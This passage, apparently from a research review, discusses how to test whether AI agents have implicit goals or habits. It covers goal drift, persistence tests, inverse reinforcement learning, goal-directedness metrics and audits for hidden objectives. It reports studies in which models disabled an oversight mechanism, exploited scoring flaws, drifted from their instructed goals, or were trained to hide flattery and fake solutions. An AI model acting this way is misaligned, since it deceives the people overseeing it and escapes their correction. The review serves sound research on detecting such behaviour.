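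A fixed routine isn't necessarily a bad habit either, since an agent that always calls only the working group also counts as having a fixed routine. MiMo made 82% of its calls to the working group when A worked again, 40% when B went on working and 17% when C took over. This is roughly what to expect from an agent that tries A, then B, then C, and sometimes gives up before C, which is not a foolish policy when failed calls matter so little.

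An agent's routines also depend on how its tools are described. In a version with five groups of storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five groups on every turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but about one group per turn when the descriptions presented them as rival providers.

Ye's test measures relearning, because the agent sees whether each call has worked. The agent could adapt by keeping a running score for each group, without representing what the tools do. The finished task keeps its value throughout, so the test is closer to experiments that break the link between an action and its outcome than to devaluation experiments. As with Hershberger's chicks, persistence is more informative than adaptation, because an agent that keeps calling broken tools and leaves the task unfinished is not responding properly to what its calls achieve.

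Even so, a model might keep retrying in case the fault clears up, as people do when they reload a web page. Ye added an instruction to reuse whatever had last worked and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's main score rose about sixfold, to 0.86, and DeepSeek's almost doubled, to 0.74, so both could adapt when told how. The instruction made little difference to the other two models, so their persistence is harder to explain as a deliberate choice.

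An experimenter could run a devaluation test by having an agent fetch room bookings with one tool and catering quotes with another, then mentioning in a separate message that nobody will be eating. The experimenter would check whether the agent requests another catering quote before it sees any further results.

### Practice inside the context

An agent's context records its own past actions, which may encourage it to continue in the same way. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. Their agents managed a simulated share portfolio. In one experiment, the lasting goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies in the portfolio, but the instructions told the agent to pursue profit until it met a certain condition. It then had to sell its high-emission shares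 and buy cleaner ones.

The researchers measured drift against a baseline run with no profit phase. If the agent put 80% of its available money into clean shares in the baseline and 60% after pursuing profit, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. They also scored failures to sell the old shares, which were generally more common than purchases of the wrong ones.

Drift tended to grow as the profit phase lengthened from 2 to 64 trading quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs. However, after the longest profit phase, with messages also urging it towards profit, it often failed to sell the shares it already held.

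This resembles Adams's finding that rats with more practice kept pressing a lever for a food they no longer wanted. But the agents' weights never changed, so any practice they had was in their context. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they emptied the context but left the portfolio as it was, longer profit phases no longer produced more drift, which suggests that the record of past actions matters.

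The researchers suspect that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. To test this, they replaced the agent's past messages with meaningless strings. Agents given more nonsense drifted more, especially models that had drifted before, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. The nonsense might also have simply confused the agents.

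Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that newer models hardly drifted from their goal over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon it. Many did drift when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

Another of their experiments comes closer to devaluation. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make reducing emissions the goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason before acting.

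An agent that keeps pursuing profit in the second phase may be copying its earlier actions, or it may take its 15 quarters of trading for profit as evidence of what its employer wants. It may also be responding to the messages it received, which in each phase encouraged it to act against its current goal and so favoured profit in the second. An experimenter could separate the first two explanations by replacing the full record with a short summary of what the agent had done. If the agent still pursued profit, it would be drawing a conclusion from its history, whereas if it did so only with the full record, copying would be more likely.

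### A key that opens nothing

In all these experiments the goal came from the instructions, but Arghal and colleagues looked for a goal that the instructions didn't supply. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a grid drawn in text characters and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model could see the whole grid and chose one move at a time.

The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This rules out a simple preference for one direction or corner, like the one that caused Langosco's maze network to fail.

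The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key every time and always reached the goal. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still collected it in 17% of runs. Three-quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key, but a random wrong move would often go that way too.

In a third kind of grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Picking up the key added no steps, so this is weaker evidence of attraction than the 17%, although the number is larger. Interpreting it also requires knowing how often the model takes the same path when the key is absent. The researchers ran the same grids without the key and found that the routes often differed, but they don't report that proportion. The model reached the goal slightly less often with the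 key (71.4%) than without it (75.5%).

### Reading the model's map

A wrong move can be sensible if the agent is mistaken about where things are. To find out whether this explained the model's mistakes, Arghal and colleagues trained a classifier on its internal activity. The classifier took the activity from just before the model began to reason, plus the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. They repeated this for every square to produce a map.

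The maps were right for about 70% of squares or a little more, but they were blurry and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal. A simpler linear classifier reached only 39% on medium-sized grids, which the researchers take as a sign that the model encodes the grid in a complicated way. But a linear classifier can only add the separate effects of activity and coordinates, and finding a goal that moves from grid to grid requires the effect of the coordinates to depend on the activity. The classifier would therefore probably have failed however simple the encoding was.

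The researchers worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is a clever way to separate mistaken beliefs from missing goals, but the figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. On an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a random move will often count as correct on an inaccurate map. Comparing the moves with maps decoded from other runs would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

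The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the map decoded from the model, with about 87% right on the real grid and 82.5% on the map. If the model were steering by the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better. The researchers suggest that the map loses information when they reduce a blurry patch to its single most likely square. Allowing several possible squares raised agreement with the map above agreement with the real grid, but it also gave each move more chances to count as right.

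The interventions give little support to the idea that the model uses this map to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues inserted activity from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place into one layer of the model. In 456 attempts, this never changed the next move. Inserting the activity at all layers at once always changed it, but that is close to showing the model a different grid. In Mini's maze network, by contrast, changing a single number could redirect the mouse. The decoded maps are therefore much stronger evidence that the model has information about where things are than that it uses this particular map to choose its moves. The model may spread the information over many layers, as the researchers suggest.

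### Three explanations for the useless key

The model might have an implicit goal of having a key. It would then head for the key because it represents that this will get it a key, and because it values having one. Nobody asked it to collect useless keys, and a detour to fetch one goes against the instruction to use as few steps as possible.

Arghal and colleagues favour a second explanation, that the model has learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. This could work in two ways, only the second of which would be like a habit. The model might represent keys as generally useful and move towards one as a means to something else. Or the letter K might simply make moves in its direction more likely, as the sight of food drew Hershberger's chicks.

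The third explanation is that the model misunderstood the prompt, which described keys and doors even when the grid had no door. The prompt included a note, marked "Important", that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door, and each turn it showed whether the agent was carrying a key. A model that reasons only briefly might well conclude that it should fetch one. This explanation should be tested first, because the test requires only rewording the prompt.

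Four variants would help to tell the explanations apart:

| Change | If it wants a key | If the letter K draws it | If it thinks it may need the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt says there is no door and the key opens nothing | Still favours the key | Still favours the key | Stops |
| The agent starts with a key | Stops | Still favours the key | Stops |
| An object with a made-up name and symbol does the key's job | Still favours the object | Stops | Still favours the object |
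| Reaching the goal with a key cancels the run | Stops, unless it wants keys for their own sake | Still favours the key | Stops |

The second variant tests contingency by giving the agent a key at the start. The agent will have a key whether or not it goes to the K, so ΔP = 1 − 1 = 0. The test could still mislead if the agent wants as many keys as possible, as Langosco's network seemed to.

The last variant is a devaluation test, which would work best in the grid with two equally short paths. The experimenter could put a key on one path and a coin on the other, then give the agent a document that says one of these objects cancels the run but doesn't mention the paths. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) similarly compares pairs of prompts that set the same writing task and differ only in what success will bring. Here the prompts would differ only in which object cancels the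 run, and the experimenter would swap the objects' positions between runs.

Suppose the agent takes the key's path in 67% of runs before either object is harmful. If this falls to 20% when keys are harmful and rises to 90% when coins are, its choice depends on each object's current value. If it stays near 67% in both cases, the agent is probably responding to the letter K itself. This second conclusion holds only if the agent can say in a separate conversation which object cancels a run and can use that fact in a different grid.

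## How far behaviour can identify a goal

The proposed tests with the useless key could separate three explanations, but someone had to think of those explanations first. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from an agent's behaviour and looks for every reward function that would make the behaviour sensible. A reward function specifies how much each situation is worth to the agent, and usually many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

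### Two goals and one set of choices

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent that always takes the shortest path to a place x in a maze. The agent might value only x, or it might also value another place, y, but less. In a simplified version of the example, a run ends when the agent reaches either place, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.8.

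| Option | If x is worth 10 and y is worth 0 | If x is worth 10 and y is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First maze: x is 3 steps away | 5.12 | 5.12 |
| First maze: y is 3 steps away | 0 | 2.05 |
| Second maze: x is 11 steps away | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Second maze: y is 4 steps away | 0 | 1.64 |

In the first maze, the agent goes to x under either reward function. In the second, it goes to x if it values only x, and to y otherwise. If it goes to y, the experimenter also learns that the agent values y less than x, but more than 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 times as much as x.

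Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose where each action leads needs few experiments to determine how much an agent values each place. The experimenter first pairs up the places and lets the agent choose within each pair, as in a knockout tournament. With 64 places, finding the agent's favourite takes six experiments, one per round, and finding its least favourite takes six more. For every other place, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between that place for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 40% chance of the best, the place is worth 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter can test all the places at once, halving the range of possible values each time, so seven more experiments, for a total of 19, determine every value to within 0.01.

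Real experimenters have less control. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the experimenter could only put up walls in a ten-by-ten maze, where one square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the value of some square by more than 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error averaged about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random selection methods. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops a similar approach for learning from a human expert.

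Experiments on behaviour can't rule out every alternative reward function. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which choice is best. Amin and Singh reasonably treat this as a change of units. An agent that values every place equally is more of a problem, because all its choices are equally good. They don't require their method to recognise such an agent, but anyone testing for implicit objectives has to consider the possibility that a system has none.

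The method also assumes that the agent makes the best possible choice in every maze and values the same things throughout. Many of Hershberger's chicks ran toward a food cup that retreated twice as fast as they approached. An observer who assumed the chicks were choosing well would have to conclude they preferred chasing food to eating it. A frozen network in an unfamiliar maze could mislead an experimenter in the same way.

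### Goals and flaws in planning

If an agent can make mistakes, the experimenter has to work out both what it values and how it turns those values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent this with a planner p, which takes a reward function R and produces a policy π:

p(R) = π

An observer can see only a system's policy, and for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. Suppose a rat keeps pressing a lever for pellets that it refuses to eat. The rat may have no desire for the pellets and be pursuing its goals badly, or it may want pellets to arrive for some reason other than eating them and be pursuing that goal well.

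It would be natural to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and they argue that some of the simplest pairs are useless:

- a planner that follows the observed policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else
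- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else

Some accounts of a person's goals add only a few lines of code to a description of the person's policy. A sensible account takes much more code, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Every sensible account also has a mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and plans to get as little of it as possible. This version is about as simple and produces exactly the same behaviour.

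Behaviour alone cannot distinguish an agent that chooses the best actions for a goal from one that has the opposite goal and chooses the worst actions for it. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to give people what they value, as Armstrong and Mindermann do. It matters less to someone who only wants to predict an AI model's behaviour, because both accounts make the same predictions.

Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so more observation doesn't solve the problem. That policy could include what a rat does after its food has made it ill, so their argument applies to devaluation tests too. Interpreting such a test requires what they call a normative assumption, about what an agent is likely to value or what counts as reasonable behaviour. Psychologists who call the rat's lever pressing a habit assume that refusing the pellets is better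 evidence of what it wants than pressing the lever is. Heyes and Dickinson make another normative assumption when they consider only actions that would be sensible given the belief and the desire. Both assumptions seem reasonable, but they don't come from the behaviour itself.

The argument covers only behaviour, but researchers can also look inside a network. The Sokoban network internally builds paths from boxes to targets, and it changes its moves when researchers edit those paths. These findings make it hard to believe that the network just follows a fixed list of responses, but they don't establish what it values.

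### Predicting choices in new situations

Nobody has seen how a model behaves in every situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer who has seen an agent act in one environment can infer about its choices in a new one. They assume that the agent does what it expects to work best, that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the first environment, and that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve.

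In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of patients have the healthier kind. The system is then used for patients who take a second drug that gives all of them healthy blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit the original data equally well but recommend different treatments for the new patients:

| | Recovery with treatment 0 | Recovery with treatment 1 |
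|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

The observer can't tell which model the system has learned, so can't tell which treatment it will choose. The data do set some limits. Patients who recovered and had healthy blood pressure made up 40% of everyone given treatment 1 and 20% of everyone given treatment 0, an advantage of 0.2 for treatment 1. The other 60% of patients never had healthy blood pressure, so the system could believe anything about how they would respond, which could change the advantage by up to 0.6 in either direction:

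0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

Because this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of the original patients had healthy blood pressure and the advantage among them were still 0.2, the range would be 0.1 to 0.3, and the observer could rule out treatment 0. Watching the system in more environments also narrows the range. But if the system has no information about how the patients have changed, only that they have, Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of earlier behaviour can rule out any choice.

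Another case is a system that has learned its own idea of health. If at least 90% of the patients who recover also count as healthy by the system's standard, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer doesn't know how recovery relates to the system's standard, the range runs from −1 to 1, which excludes nothing. Anyone looking for an implicit objective knows almost this little at the start, which is a good reason to test a model in the new situation instead of predicting its choices from old behaviour.

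### Scoring a candidate goal

An alternative is to propose a goal and calculate how well it explains what the agent does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG = max E[Σ (log π′(a | s) − log(1/n))]

Here n is the number of available actions and π′ is a policy that predicts the agent's behaviour. This policy must be as random as possible while achieving a given amount of the proposed goal. The max is taken over that amount to find the best predictions, Σ sums over the agent's decisions, and E averages over what the agent actually does. The score therefore measures how much better the goal predicts the agent's actions than random guessing would.

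Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese and one that always goes away from it both score about 0.69, because the goal predicts the behaviour of both perfectly. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

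The score depends only on how the agent behaves in the situations where researchers observe it. A rat that always presses a lever for food gets the highest possible score for food, whether it presses out of habit or because it wants the food. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observing behaviour under interventions might separate true goals from those that merely happen to fit the observed behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

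MacDermott and colleagues also have a version of their score that searches for the best-fitting goal, but researchers using it still have to choose which variables the goal could be about. If the real goal involves something they didn't include, the score may be misleadingly low. If they include the agent's own actions, any agent that never varies its response to a situation gets the highest score, because it might value doing whatever it does. An intermediate step can also score as high as the goal it serves, or higher. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a coding agent can affect a grader's approval only by passing tests, it will score at least as high for passing tests as for approval.

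A low score can also just mean that the agent is incompetent. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare how well a model does with how well it could do:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are imprecise. The researchers separately test how accurately the model measures a single block, then use its errors to simulate the towers it should be able to build. If random towers average 15 centimetres, and the model should be able to reach 17 but actually reaches 16.5, its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

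"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" (2025) measures how fully models use their abilities towards a goal they are given. Most of the models tested fell short of a full score on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without remeasuring. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

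Everitt and colleagues score how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so a high score doesn't show whether it has other goals, though a low score might suggest one. They mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. But a model might also measure too little because it misjudges how much precision the larger task needs. An experimenter would have to propose the desire for a short answer as a separate goal and test it, for instance with a task in which taking extra measurements makes the final answer shorter.

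### The dispute over objectivity

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, denies that scores like these measure anything objective. It argues that goals are hard to specify exactly and gives cases where the scores fail. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every route is equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering. In another, two mice compete for the same cheese. What each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

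Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside an agent can identify its goal. The same goal can have many internal forms, and a mouse might seek cheese while representing it only as something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks only sorted points and had no outcomes to pursue. The Sokoban probes, by contrast, read a network's activity, which may be easier to interpret than its weights.

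Claims about goals can still be judged by what they predict when somebody changes the situation. An experimenter can put cheese in the empty grid and see whether the mouse goes to it. The claim that the mouse wants cheese and the claim that it wants anything yellow lead to different predictions about a yellow sponge and a piece of white cheese. Such tests can never identify one exact description of the goal, because "wants cheese" and "wants cheese on weekdays" lead to the same predictions until somebody runs a test at the weekend. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that attributing goals can be useful in practice, so the two sides are closer than the title of their paper suggests.

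### Lessons from ape language

People can easily read a goal into a few striking examples. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers took this as evidence of real language, although she might have been naming the water and then the bird.

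The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, but he recorded every session and analysed the signs statistically. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. In his longest "sentence", a string of 16 signs, Nim asked for an orange over and over, with no grammar. He seems to have learned that making plenty of relevant signs brought food sooner, so the string is quite good evidence that he wanted an orange but poor evidence that he had language.

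Summerfield and colleagues blame the failure on excitement about an astonishing idea, researchers' strong desire for it to be true, reliance on anecdotes without proper comparisons, and the lack of a clear theory of what would count as language. They see similar weaknesses in the work on scheming. In one well-known study, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, and some models then disabled an oversight mechanism. This shows that the models could do it, but is weak evidence about whether they would without such a strong instruction.

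They recommend fewer anecdotes, proper control conditions, clearer theories and less talk of mental states where the evidence doesn't justify it. They want better methods because they take the danger of scheming seriously. The experiments with opposite beliefs about a grader are a good example of what they ask for. The researchers began with a striking anecdote, then made a comparison that could have given the opposite result.

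Prompts can also influence a model much as Nim's trainers influenced him. The instruction about picking up the key in Arghal's grid may have been a cue of this kind. As a control, the prompts could be written by someone who doesn't know the hypothesis, and the responses classified by someone who doesn't know which condition each came from.

### Planting an objective and looking for it

Terrace could check what Nim had really been doing by watching the recordings again. Researchers can check a test's accuracy by planting an objective in a trained network and seeing whether the test finds it.

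*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of this kind by Marks and colleagues in 2025. Marks's team trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal this objective when asked. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. That is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Teams also can't repeat an audit once they know the objective.

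Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh as often as needed. They gave it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and fake solutions to impossible programming problems. Some versions learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The researchers also trained all of them not to confess. The investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right.

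The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. Its success rate rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. The rate fell to 22.3% with a tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these leads.

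Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the more effective training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tool that does very well on behaviour planted one way can therefore be almost useless when the behaviour was planted differently.

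All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. These false positives matter most when hidden objectives are rare. Suppose 5% of models have a hidden objective, and a test detects 60% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of models without one. Out of 1,000 models, the test would correctly flag 30 and wrongly flag 95, so only 24% of the flagged models would have a hidden objective.

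The audits also measure what a model tends to do, which is different from whether it acts to bring about an outcome. A model that always flatters its users might do so in order to please them, or it might only have learned to start its answers with a compliment. To check whether a devaluation test can distinguish a goal from a habit, researchers would need to plant a goal in one model and a habit in another, with the same behaviour during training. But choosing the training examples doesn't guarantee which of the two a model learns. It would be safer to confirm first that the test distinguishes between small programs whose workings are known, such as one that searches for a route to an outcome and one that looks up its moves in a table.

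Planted objectives may also be easier to find than ones that arise unplanned. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant an objective changes a small part of the network that is fairly easy to interpret, whereas an unplanned objective might be spread more widely. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour also has a description it can reveal, which a model with an unplanned objective might lack. On the other hand, a model with an unplanned objective may never have been trained to hide it, which could make the objective easier to find.

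Models that have learned to exploit a flawed reward, like those Redwood Research trained on programming tasks, are a useful middle case. The researchers know which flaw the training rewarded, but they didn't choose what the model would come to pursue. Because nobody knows for certain what that is, researchers can compare tests on such a model but can't say for certain which is right.
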